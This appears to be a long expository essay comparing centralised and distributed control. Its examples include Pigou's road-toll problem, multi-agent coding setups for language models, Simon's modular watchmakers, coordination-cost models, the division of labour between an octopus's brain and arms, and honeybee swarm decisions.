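In the problems so far, everyone wants the same outcome. Distributed decisions can also go wrong when everyone is perfectly informed but pursues their own interests.

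The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. A large number of drivers can choose between two roads. The wide road always takes an hour, while the narrow one takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour driving. If half of them took the wide road instead, the average would be

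½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour.

When drivers choose selfishly, their total travel time is therefore 4/3 of the optimum. This is the worst possible ratio in any road network where delays grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*). If each driver adds noticeably to the traffic, the ratio can reach 5/2.

A traffic centre that only collected and shared information wouldn't help, because the drivers already know everything relevant. If it told half of them to take the wide road, each of those drivers could save half an hour by disobeying. The centre would need the power to enforce its instructions or change the drivers' incentives. A toll on the narrow road would work and still let drivers choose their route. If the toll equalled what half an hour is worth to them, both roads would be equally attractive when traffic splits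 evenly.

A toll would be useless in the two-bit game, where the agents already want to win but need a message to learn what they can't see. But better communication won't stop the parts of a distributed system from competing with one another, so the right fix depends on why the system is doing badly.

### Conflicting assumptions in software

Programmers who build teams of language-model agents have met a practical version of the information problem. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, became well known for arguing against such teams. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), one of its founders, imagines asking a team for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird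 that moves incorrectly, and a final agent has to combine them.

Giving both sub-agents the original request doesn't fully solve this. The orchestrator may have learned other important details from a long conversation with the user or from files. Yan therefore recommends sharing an agent's full history, not just individual messages. But two sub-agents with identical histories can still choose different visual styles if they work at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

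The agents in the two-bit game knew which bit to send, but a coding agent makes hundreds of small choices and often can't tell which will matter to others. In Witsenhausen's problem, the second controller could infer something from the first one's action, but agents working in parallel can't do this.

Yan's default solution was a single agent that does everything in sequence, so that each step can take account of all the earlier ones. For tasks that exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, he suggested using a second model to compress the history into its key decisions, though this is hard to get right. He also expected agents to become better at communicating. His evidence came from building a commercial product, and he didn't report a controlled comparison between one agent and a team.

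Cognition has since revised part of this view. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, says that some teams of agents now work well, provided that "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can contribute information or advice but only one makes the changes. In one arrangement, a weaker model consults a stronger one when it gets stuck. This didn't work very well with Cognition's own smaller model, which was poor at recognising when it needed help, but it worked better between leading models with different strengths.

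Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large job among several copies of itself. Yan reports that managers tended to give overly detailed instructions and to assume that the copies had information they had not been given. This arrangement seems to conflict with his single-writer rule, since the copies presumably write code too. He still regards unstructured networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction".

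Yan reports that Devin's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. He says review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's history, which is nearly the reverse of his earlier advice to share everything. One reason he gives is that a fresh reviewer can question a bad instruction that the coding agent simply followed. Another is that language models make worse decisions as their input grows longer. He doesn't give a matching figure for a reviewer that has seen the history, however, and he plays down the possibility that two agents running on the same model will miss the same bugs.

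The argument that a centre with all the information can never do worse than its parts assumes that the centre can ignore whatever it doesn't need. If Yan is right about long histories, a language model with hours of work in its context can't reliably do that, so it may decide better when it sees less. The coding agent still needs its full history after the review, to judge which of the reviewer's complaints conflict with what the user asked for.

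## The view that the division should follow the structure of the task

Octopus arm segments can safely be controlled separately only if they can bend independently. On the third view, the same principle applies to tasks in general, so a designer should find out which decisions strongly affect one another, put each group of such decisions under one decision-maker, and let the groups work separately. The best-known defence of this idea is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and was a founder of artificial intelligence research.

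### The two watchmakers

Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

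If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora finishes a subassembly without interruption with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90, though he needs 111 of them for each watch. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

The exact figure is closer to 2,000. If each addition succeeds with probability *q*, completing *k* in a row takes (*q*^−*k* − 1)/(1 − *q*) attempted additions on average. That is about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and about 1,170 for Hora's, whose subassemblies take 10.6 each. Simon's estimate counts only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly what he loses when an attempt fails, but nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten additions.

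Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. With a 0.1% chance of interruption, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because he makes 1,000 additions and Hora makes 1,110.

Simon uses the parable to explain why so many complex things consist of smaller stable things, as bodies consist of cells and cells of molecules. Complex things built this way are the ones that had time to evolve. He extends the idea to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone guessing blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500.

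The parable is an argument for modules, but neither story is about who makes the decisions. Hora makes all of them himself, and Simon calls any system of parts within parts a hierarchy, whether or not one part gives orders to another. The parable therefore leaves open whether each module should have its own decision-maker.

### Near-decomposability

Simon illustrates near-decomposability, or weak interaction between subsystems, by imagining a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through a lot. The example below has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Its numbers are invented, and give the degrees per hour that one cubicle gains for each degree by which another is warmer.

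| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Say the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A, and at 15 and 5 degrees in room B. After three hours, the two cubicles in each room differ by only about 0.02 degrees, but the rooms are still at about 24 and 11 degrees. It takes about a hundred hours for the rooms to come within 0.3 degrees of each other.

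In the short run, then, each room's temperature settles almost independently of the other's. In the long run the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

The fairly obvious way to divide control in such a building is to have somebody in each room deal with the fast changes there, and a centre that receives one number from each room deal with the slow changes between them. Hayek's complaint that reports to a centre lose local details has little force here, since the differences within a room disappear in a few hours. Simon thought organisations probably work similarly, with senior executives planning further ahead and dealing with one another less often.

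### When the parts are less separate

Hora's method works only because his watch has subassemblies that hold together on their own and because he knows from the start how they fit. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, object that evolution has no such plan and has to search for arrangements that work. The parable doesn't show that modules make this search easier. The clicking safe does involve a search, but its dials are completely independent, so grouping them into larger modules would achieve nothing.

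Watson and Pollack also point out that parts with few connections can still depend heavily on each other. In the building, for example, room A starts at an average of 25 degrees and ends up at 17.5, entirely because of room B. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections between subsystems matter less, because those connections' effects are nonlinear and hard to predict.

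Designers also have to find the right modules. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) describes how Intel had separate teams design the modules of its Itanium chip. When the engineers first put the modules together, the chip was too big to manufacture economically. Later, speeding up the signals in one module kept forcing other teams to rework theirs.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a firm that has to make 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions fall into five groups of six, with strong links within each group and a few between groups, but the firm doesn't know this and may divide them among its teams differently. In each period, every team tries reversing one of its decisions and keeps the change if it raises the team's own score. Random decisions give the firm an average score of about 0.5.

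With five teams that matched the true groups, the firm reached 0.680 after 100 periods. A single team in charge of everything could try only one change at a time, so it had reached 0.663 by then, but it kept improving and reached 0.685 by period 1,000. Thirty teams with one decision each did far worse. Their score fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 because each team kept making changes that helped itself and disrupted the others. Getting the number of teams slightly wrong mattered little, as the results for three or six teams were statistically indistinguishable from those for five.

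So when designers are unsure, they seem to do better with too few modules than with too many. Modules limit damage, as in the parable, but they also let people replace one component with a better design and keep the rest, as Stern (2010) notes in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*. The exception came when Ethiraj and Levinthal's firms could improve only by copying modules from one another. Dividing the decisions too finely then did less harm than dividing them too coarsely, but overly fine divisions were worse again once the firms could also experiment for themselves.

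### What coordination costs

Even a good division has a price, because the parts still have to communicate. Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Let one agent finish a task in 1 unit of time. A share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* agents split the rest equally, and each pair of agents spends time *c* communicating. The task then takes

T = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* + *c*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

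The first two terms are Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computers. However many agents there are, the time can't fall below *s*. The last term grows roughly with the square of the team's size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this kind of growth to Brooks's law, a warning from software engineering about adding people to a late project. (This is Fred Brooks, not the roboticist.)

If the agents communicate only through a hub, there are *n* − 1 connections instead of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and the last term becomes *c*(*n* − 1). With *c* = 0.002, the best team sizes are:

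| Sequential share | Every pair communicates | Everyone communicates through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 agents, time 0.27 | 21 agents, time 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 5 or 6 agents, time 0.78 | 12 agents, time 0.75 |

The hub cuts the best time by about a third when most of the work can happen in parallel, but neither arrangement helps much when most of it is sequential. A team can also be too large. If a tenth of the work is sequential and every pair of agents communicates, 30 agents take exactly as long as one.

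*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on the first part of this model. The experimenters assigned the pieces of each task in advance, to minimise interference from coordination, and timed teams of different sizes. The teams' speedups stayed within the limit set by Amdahl's law, and highly sequential tasks sped up very little.

The hub's advantage is less certain, because the formula assumes that pairs communicate one at a time. If different pairs can talk at the same time, 20 agents can all speak to one another in 19 rounds, the same number a hub needs to speak to the other 19. The universal scalability law, a formula for computer systems presented in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), is consistent with this. It accounts for interactions between all pairs, but when rearranged to give time, it has the same form as the hub version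 of the model.

A hub would still reduce the time agents spend communicating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) models each connection as taking up a fixed fraction of an agent's time. If that fraction is 2%, a team of 51 agents who all talk to one another has no time left for the task. In a reporting tree of the same size, the average agent spends only about 4% of its time communicating. But if all 50 others report directly to one agent, that agent spends all its time communicating. Layers of managers would share the load, but messages would take longer to arrive.

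The illustration also assumes that messages only slow the team down. As *Avalon-M1* points out, communication can stop agents from duplicating work and can catch their mistakes. The illustration also ignores the possibility that a hub might fail or pass on a bad summary. The formula measures only how long the task takes, so a team that finishes sooner may still have used more computation in total. The best team sizes in the table are therefore not recommendations for a real system.

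### Two mixed designs

One compromise is for a centre to set goals while the parts work out how to reach them, as may happen in the octopus. In Simon's building, a manager could choose a temperature for each room and let a thermostat there control the heating. The manager wouldn't need to know about individual cubicles or react to every open door.

This works as long as the rooms don't need more heat than their shared boiler can supply. Suppose the boiler supplies 10 kilowatts, and two rooms need 6 and 7 to reach their target temperatures. The boiler could heat either room alone, but together they need 13. Somebody has to lower a target or ration the heat, and the manager needs to know only each room's total demand to do this. The centre therefore keeps the decision about the shared boiler, much as the manager in Arrow and Radner's theory divides resources among local processes.

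Another compromise is to centralise only the training. Researchers who train groups of agents by trial and error often give them extra information during training, then make each agent act only on what it can observe itself. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes this as the most common approach for such groups. Full central control could perform better, but quickly becomes impractical as the group grows.

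*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains one of the main versions. Each agent has an "actor", a program that chooses the agent's actions based on that agent's own history. During training, a central "critic" estimates how much reward the whole group can expect, and the training program uses these estimates to adjust every actor. The actors no longer need the critic once training ends.

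Such training could get the two octopus segments to bend left together, because the critic has information about both. But it can't help with information that arrives after training, so agents in the two-bit game would still win only 75% of the time. The agents also have no centre to change their rules if the task differs from the one they trained on.

### Where the three views disagree

Almost everyone accepts some mixture of central and local control, so they disagree about narrower questions, such as whether local control needs a centre above it. Supporters of central integration expect that somebody will eventually have to settle conflicts like the one over the boiler. Supporters of distributed control think local signals can often settle them, as prices do in Hayek's account. On the third view, whether a centre is needed depends on how much the parts have to share.

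It's also unclear whether useful modules arise by themselves. Simon thought evolution would favour them, but he admitted that we might see hierarchies everywhere partly because other complex systems are too hard for us to understand. If modules don't form on their own, a designer has to choose them, and Ethiraj and Levinthal's thirty teams show that the choice can turn out very badly.

For AI systems, a more practical question is whether extra agents help when total compute is held constant. Kim and colleagues examined this across 260 configurations. A team must use some of its compute for messages between agents, and a single agent could have used that compute on the task. To outperform the single agent, the team needs an offsetting advantage, such as independent judgements whose errors cancel.

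Finally, people disagree about whether good behaviour by the parts carries over to the whole. It would if the parts were completely independent. But in the simulation with thirty teams, every team kept only the changes that improved its own results, and the firm as a whole still barely improved.

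## How the octopus controls its arms

Biologists agree that octopus arms do a great deal without detailed instructions from the brain, but they disagree about whether the arms decide anything for themselves. Deciding what to do, such as reaching for a crab, is different from deciding how to do it, such as where to bend the arm. An arm could control every detail of a movement without influencing what the animal chooses to do.

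### The nervous system of an arm

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, a similar number to a dog. In *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante divides them roughly as follows:

| Part | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|
| Central brain | 45–50 million |
| Two optic lobes, which process what the eyes see | 120–180 million |
| Eight arms together | 350 million |

Each arm therefore has about 44 million neurons, nearly as many as the central brain but only about a quarter as many as the central brain and optic lobes combined. Any comparison between an arm and "the brain" depends on whether the optic lobes are included.

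The neuron counts in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* (Levy and Hochner, 2017) come from papers that the zoologist J. Z. Young published in 1963 and 1965, and recent papers still repeat them. Young estimated the totals by counting cells in slices of tissue and scaling up. A modern recount might change them quite a bit, but the arms would still have more neurons than the brain and optic lobes together unless the arm count fell by about half.

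The largest nerve structure in each arm is the axial nerve cord, which runs down the centre and widens above each of the 200 to 300 suckers. It contains the neurons that drive the arm's muscles and receives signals from the suckers and skin. Each sucker also has a small cluster of neurons called a sucker ganglion. These ganglia don't connect directly to one another, so a message from one sucker to the next goes through the axial cord. Four thinner nerve cords run through the surrounding muscle.

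At the base of each arm, a nerve links the axial cord to the brain, and a ring of nerve tissue called the interbrachial commissure links the cord to the other seven arms. This lets signals pass between arms without going through the brain.

Only about 4,000 fibres carry signals from the brain to each arm. *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm* (Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a rough calculation of about 1,500 motor neurons in every millimetre of an average arm. If each fibre served one particular spot, the brain could still choose where an arm bends by picking the right fibre.

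Zullo and colleagues tested this idea on 19 pieces of arm. They exposed the nerve cord, left a small strip of muscle attached near the middle, and stimulated the long fibres on either side of the strip. Commands from the brain normally arrive from the side nearer the body. If the fibres that control the strip ended where it was attached, stimulating the side nearer the tip should have had little effect, but the muscle contracted about as readily when they stimulated either side. Moving the electrode up to 3 centimetres away made no clear difference.

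The most likely explanation is that a fibre from the brain contacts motor neurons all along the arm, so one command reaches many places at once. But the same bundles also carry fibres that begin and end inside the arm, and the electrodes may have activated those too.

The signals travelled at 2.5 to 3 metres per second. At that speed, a signal from the tip of a 25-centimetre arm to the brain and the reply would take nearly a fifth of a second just to travel along the arm, which is slow if food is about to slip from a sucker.

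### Segments, tracts and cords between arms

*Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2025) reported that the axial cord consists of a row of segments, with seven or eight for each sucker. An octopus arm with 200 suckers would have around 1,500 segments. Squid arms are also segmented, as are the sucker-covered ends of squid's two long tentacles, but the tentacle stalks, which have hardly any suckers, have indistinct segments at best. This suggests that the segments are involved in controlling flexible limbs that carry suckers.

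The segments are not fully independent modules. Neighbouring segments send nerves to different parts of the surrounding muscle, so no segment can control a complete slice of the arm by itself. Olson and colleagues point out that many robot designs give each segment its own slice. The earlier calculation, in which every segment picks its own position, makes the same simplification.

Nerves from different parts of a sucker also keep their arrangement inside the cord, which gives the cord a map of the sucker's surface. The arm therefore has information about which part of a sucker is touching something, even if much of this detail never reaches the brain.

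Distant parts of an arm also have to work together. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (2026) describes four bundles of fibres that run lengthwise inside the cord, two on the side nearer the suckers and two on the opposite side. The large tracts that lead to the brain also seem to contain fibres that connect one part of the arm to another. Some of these connections mainly serve the suckers, and others mainly serve the arm's muscles. An arm may therefore be able to coordinate itself from base to tip without help from the brain.

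Researchers have also found longer routes between arms. Scientific American's *How Octopus Arms Bypass the Brain* describes how Adam Kuuspalu, Melina Hale and colleagues traced the thin cords nearest the suckers in very young octopuses. Each cord ran the length of one arm and continued into another arm two places away, and the pattern was the same for all eight arms.

All of this shows where signals could travel, but not whether they do or what they would make an arm do. The biologist Robyn Crook, who wasn't involved in the work on the thin cords, told Scientific American that it wasn't yet clear whether the cords send signals over long distances.

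### What arms can do without the brain

In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between octopus arms and the brain, then stimulated the arms mechanically or electrically. The arms extended almost exactly as they do when an intact octopus reaches for something. The instructions for this movement must therefore be in the arm itself.

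This is strong evidence about how an octopus reaches, but it shows little about what starts the reach, because the experimenters' stimulation replaced the command that would normally come from the brain. The science writer Kate Wong reported the team's suggestion that the brain may set the general direction while the arm controls the details.

Severed arms can do more than extend. In older experiments that Carls-Diamante describes, their suckers went on gripping whatever touched them for up to three hours. When pricked with a needle, a freshly cut arm pulled away and then bent in a way that would bring its suckers to the needle. The suckers gripped harder than in an intact animal, perhaps because the brain usually restrains them.

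Food experiments show this restraint more directly. According to *Designing Brains for Pain*, a severed arm will accept a sardine but reject one soaked in bitter quinine, so an arm can make at least this simple distinction without the brain. When researchers removed the upper part of the brain and left the lower part connected, the arms stopped rejecting things. When they spared the inferior frontal system, a region of the upper brain, the arms still rejected things. Apparently, the lower brain suppresses the rejection reflex and the inferior frontal system promotes it.

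The octopus's hundreds of suckers also avoid gripping its other arms. Sivitilli and colleagues describe a chemical in the skin that stops suckers from attaching. This works in severed arms, so it doesn't depend on the brain, but the brain of an intact octopus seems able to override it.

These abilities seem less extraordinary alongside those of other animals. An article in Our Narratives compares the arms to eight spinal cords and notes that a mouse's spinal cord can also control walking movements after it is disconnected from the brain. The article acknowledges that the octopus's arms differ from spinal cords in complexity and autonomy.

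*In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* (Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the nerve cords of detached arms. The researchers removed two arms from each of seven octopuses, at least three weeks apart, and stimulated each arm in several places. They used activity in the cord to predict the arm's response, with a reported confidence of 89% for whether it would move and 75% for whether it would move sideways or grasp. The recordings help to explain how an arm turns a stimulus into a movement, but because the arms were detached, they can't show what an intact octopus leaves its arms to control.

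### Stimulating the brain

Another way to study the division of labour is to stimulate the brain and watch which arms move. In *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues (2009) did this by stimulating the basal lobes, the highest movement centres in the brain, of octopuses that were free to move around. MindBlog's *How would you control eight legs?* (2009) reports that they used 35 electrodes.

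A human brain has a rough map of the body, so stimulating one place moves a hand and stimulating another moves a foot. Zullo and colleagues found no such map in the octopus, and no site they stimulated moved one arm, or any other body part, on its own. Stronger stimulation produced more complex movements made up of simpler ones, from sites scattered across wide regions of the brain.

This evidence underlies Carls-Diamante's view that the brain's commands are global. If so, the arms must help determine which arm responds. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* also raises the possibility that the brain can't tell the arms apart very well.

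That claim goes further than the experiment justifies. An electrode activates many nearby neurons together, whereas a command to one arm might depend on a particular combination of neurons spread across the brain, which stimulating a single site would never produce. Lower motor centres might also send commands to single arms even if the basal lobes don't. The experiment does show that the octopus has no simple body map in the areas Zullo and colleagues stimulated.

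Such a map might be of little use to an octopus. Levy and Hochner argue that a skeleton keeps body parts in fairly fixed relationships, which makes a map a useful reference. An octopus arm can bend almost anywhere, so its parts have no fixed positions to record. *Cephalopod Brains* mentions a related proposal that the higher centres track how activity unfolds over time rather than where things are in the body.

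### What octopuses learned in mazes

If an octopus's brain had no information about individual arms, the animal should struggle to guide one arm to a particular place. For a long time, this seemed to be true. The zoologist M. J. Wells thought that keeping track of a single arm would need an exceptional computing mechanism, and he saw no evidence that an octopus had one.

In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) tested whether octopuses can use sight to guide an arm. They built a maze that an octopus could reach into with only one arm, with three compartments, one of which had a visual marker. Octopuses learned to guide the arm to the marked compartment, which required them to combine what they saw with the arm's movement. An arm probably couldn't have done this alone, because information from the eyes goes to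 the brain.

However, the octopuses might have steered the arm by watching it, as someone can guide a numb hand by looking at it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the brain can feel where an arm is or what it is touching.

Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, therefore used opaque mazes. In the first of two experiments described by OIST, six common octopuses each put an arm into a Y-shaped tube. Each branch ended in a box containing food, but a net blocked the food on one side. The unblocked side was always the left for some animals and always the right for others. An octopus succeeded in a trial if it pushed its arm into the unblocked box. If it chose the other box, the researchers removed the maze.

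Five of the six octopuses eventually learned which way to go. They pushed or unrolled the arm quickly in one direction instead of feeling their way around the tube.

In the second experiment, one branch was rough and the other smooth. Another six octopuses had to learn which texture led to food, and the correct texture could be on either side. Five succeeded after many trials. They moved more slowly than the octopuses in the first experiment, feeling the surface of one branch and then either continuing or switching to the other.

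The second result is better evidence that the brain uses sensations from the arm. An octopus could solve the first maze by repeating the command that had last produced food, even if it felt nothing. This wouldn't work with the textures, because the correct direction kept changing.

In both experiments, learning transferred to arms the octopus had not used in training. If an octopus learned with one arm that the rough branch leads to food, and the memory were stored only in that arm, it would at first choose correctly about half the time with a second arm. The octopuses' success with new arms is therefore strong evidence against separate learning in each arm.

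The transfer of learning between arms doesn't quite prove Gutnick's view that the learning happens in the brain, because the information could in principle have travelled around the ring that joins the arms. Researchers could test this by cutting an untrained arm's connections to the ring, leaving its link to the brain intact, and seeing whether it still performs as well. For now, storage in the brain is the more plausible explanation, since the brain is already known to handle learning and memory in other tasks.

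Central learning is still compatible with a good deal of local control. The brain might have received information about the texture on every trial and signalled the arm to continue or stop. Or it might have sent the arm a general preference for rough surfaces, which the arm then applied locally, somewhat as a severed arm accepts one sardine and rejects another. The maze results fit both possibilities. Twelve animals are a small sample, though similar results in two different tasks make a fluke less likely.

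### Which arm moves next

An octopus often uses several arms at once, so something has to determine which ones. When it crawls, for example, the suckers on an arm grip the ground and a section of the arm lengthens, pushing the body away. Levy and Hochner report that each arm pushes in one fixed direction that depends on its place around the body, and that all arms push about equally hard.

An octopus can change direction without turning its body by choosing which arms push. If two neighbouring arms are 45 degrees apart and each pushes with a force of 1 unit, the combined force is 2cos(22.5°), or about 1.85 units, in the direction midway between the two forces.

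Insects usually walk with a regular rhythm, which simple nerve circuits produce. Levy and Hochner found no such rhythm in crawling or walking octopuses and concluded that the animals choose which arms to use from moment to moment. Sivitilli and colleagues suggest that the brain may make these choices. But they cite evidence that an arm coordinates less well with the others after losing its connections to the nerve ring that links the arms, so part of the coordination probably happens outside the brain. Touching one arm can make its neighbour turn towards the point of contact even when the brain is disconnected.

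*How octopuses use and recruit additional arms to find and manipulate visually hidden items* (Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues, 2025) examines how octopuses choose arms when they can't see what they are handling. The researchers gave 14 octopuses an artificial rock dome with four openings, each bent so that the animals couldn't look inside. The dome contained one of five items, including a live crab, a plastic crab and a plastic rock. Cameras recorded the arms through a glass side.

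Over 117 trials, the octopuses brought in an additional arm to handle an item 394 times. The new arm was next to the previous one in 44% of cases. If every other arm had been equally likely, this would have happened 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. So the octopuses favoured neighbouring arms, as one might expect from the ring, but more than half the time they used an arm further away.

The thin cords that connect arms two places apart might help with these longer jumps, but the experiment gives little evidence that they do. The octopuses recruited the second arm over significantly more often than the arm directly opposite, but there are two arms two places away and only one opposite, so chance would also produce a difference. They didn't recruit the second and third arms over at significantly different rates. Gendreau and colleagues noticed that the octopuses mostly recruited a distant arm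 when it was already near an opening, which suggests that the arm's position mattered more than its nerve connections.

The brain's influence seems clearest at the start of a trial. The first arm to enter the dome was one of the four front arms in 88 of the 117 trials, presumably because the octopus approached by sight. On later approaches, front and back arms went in first about equally often. Gendreau and colleagues think the arms may have made the sweeping search movements with little help from the brain, while handling an item with several arms probably involved both the brain and the arms' own control. But they only filmed the animals, and either the brain or the arms could have produced the same movements.

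### One reach from start to finish

The best-supported account of how an octopus reaches for food is as follows.

1. The octopus sees a crab. Its optic lobes process the image, and the brain selects reaching from its available actions.
2. The brain sets the direction in which the base of the arm points, both up or down and left or right.
3. A command travels along the arm without giving detailed instructions to each muscle. Circuits in the arm produce a wave of stiffening that moves from the base towards the tip.
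4. The wave pushes a bend along the arm, which unrolls towards the crab. The part of the arm behind the bend may also lengthen.
5. When a sucker touches the crab, neighbouring suckers turn towards it and join in the grip.
6. The octopus brings the crab to its mouth by bending the arm at a temporary elbow.

Levy and Hochner estimate that the brain has to control only three or four quantities when an arm reaches. Two set the direction, one moves the bend along the arm, and a fourth may control how the arm lengthens. The bend's speed and position follow a fairly standard pattern. *Kinematic decomposition and classification of octopus arm movements* distinguishes a fast version of the movement with a sharp bend from a slower one with a gentle bend.

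The temporary elbow is a good example of local control. To bring food straight to the mouth, the sections of arm on either side of the elbow should be about the same length, but the octopus may be holding the food anywhere along the arm. Two waves of muscle activity start at the same time, one from the base of the arm and one from where the suckers hold the food, and the elbow forms where they meet.

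If the food is a distance *L* from the base of the arm and both waves travel at speed *v*, the waves meet after a time *L*/(2*v*), at a distance *L*/2 from the base. An octopus holding a crab 20 centimetres along its arm would therefore form an elbow at about 10 centimetres. Because the meeting point of the waves sets the elbow's position, the brain does not need information about where the crab is.

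How the command reaches the right arm is the least certain part of this account. Octopuses in the mazes could use one arm at a time, but nobody has found a site in the brain's higher motor centres that moves a single arm. The account also covers only a small part of what octopuses do. *Octopus arms exhibit exceptional flexibility* lists reaching and fetching as the only two movement plans that had been described in detail, and an octopus in a confined space may pull its food straight in instead. The brain and arms may divide the work quite differently when an octopus opens a jar.

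### Does an octopus have nine brains?

Gutnick says that some scientists think of the octopus as having nine brains, one in the centre and a smaller one in each arm. This is reasonable if a brain is any large group of neurons that processes sensations and controls movements, since every arm has one. However, a mouse's spinal cord is also a brain by this definition.

Most people probably use "mind" to mean something more, such as an organ that can learn, choose between goals and pursue them. There is good evidence that the central brain learns and selects actions. The experiments on severed arms show reflexes and complex movements, but they don't show an arm learning a task or pursuing a goal that the rest of the animal doesn't share. If each arm had a separate mind in this sense, it would be surprising for an untrained arm to know what another had learned in a maze.

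Carls-Diamante describes a proposal that the octopus has two brains, the central one and a second made up of the arms' eight connected nerve cords. This fits the anatomy better than counting each arm separately, because a ring of nerve tissue joins the cords. Under the same proposal, the arms' network could store patterns of activity for minutes, or perhaps up to an hour, and use them to build a map of the arm. This is still a hypothesis, but if researchers confirmed it, the arms would have a kind of memory, and comparing their network to a spinal cord would understate what it can do.

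The evidence fits a central brain that usually chooses the action, and arms that work out much of the movement and can influence what happens next. This is one of the mixed designs described earlier, so "nine brains" is a misleading description of how the octopus makes decisions.

### Did this layout make the octopus clever?

The octopus is intelligent and has distributed control, but it also has excellent eyes, large optic lobes and a soft body, and it spends its life hunting for hidden food. Any of these traits might have favoured intelligence, so the octopus alone can't show that distributed control produces it.

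An octopus needs many neurons near its muscles and suckers just to move its eight boneless arms well. This might also explain the layout of its nervous system. The arms' neurons could then have little to do with the octopus's cleverness. In the mazes, the learning that makes octopuses look clever seems to have happened mainly in the brain.

Comparing more species would help less than it might seem. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish inherited many features from common ancestors, so the species aren't independent tests. Gutnick, Rokhsar and Kuba, in *Cephalopod behaviour*, also describe habitats ranging from the deep sea to the coast, which give the animals different things to see and respond to. If a species with more neurons in its arms did better on some test, its way of life could be the reason.

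According to *NSF Workshop Report*, octopuses' reputation for high intelligence is based partly on anecdotes. Their intelligence is difficult to assess because they are hard to watch in the wild, bare laboratory tanks may make their behaviour less flexible, and tasks designed for land animals are hard to adapt for them.

Ideally, researchers would compare two octopuses that differed only in how they divided control between the brain and the arms. They cannot create such a pair, but they can simulate a many-limbed body and change only its controller.

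## How bee swarms and ant colonies decide without a leader

A honeybee swarm can show how well a group decides with nobody in charge, which an octopus can't because it always has a brain above its arms. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with their queen, settle in a cluster nearby and spend a few days choosing a new home. The queen plays no part in the choice. In the field experiments below, she sat in a small cage the whole time, so she can't have inspected any of the sites.

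### From scouting to departure

A few hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts. Together they typically find a dozen or more cavities and judge each on at least six properties, including its volume and the size of its entrance. A scout that likes a site returns to the cluster and advertises it with a waggle dance, a repeated run that shows other bees where to fly.

Honey bee scouts dance more strongly for better nest sites. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, filmed scouts visiting a 40-litre nest box, which bees like, and a 15-litre one, which they accept if they find nothing better. Dances for the large box averaged 35 to 38 waggle runs, and dances for the small one averaged 13 or 14. But individual dances varied a lot, so a bee that watched only one could easily misjudge the site.

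Bees that follow waggle dances don't seem to compare them. They appear to pick one at random, so a site with three times as many waggle runs gets about three times as many recruits. Each recruit then inspects the site herself before she dances for it. *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List and colleagues, 2009) attributes much of the swarm's reliability to this combination, in which scouts depend on one another to find sites but judge their quality independently. The combination protects the swarm from the kind of copying that makes majorities less reliable in Condorcet's jury theorem.

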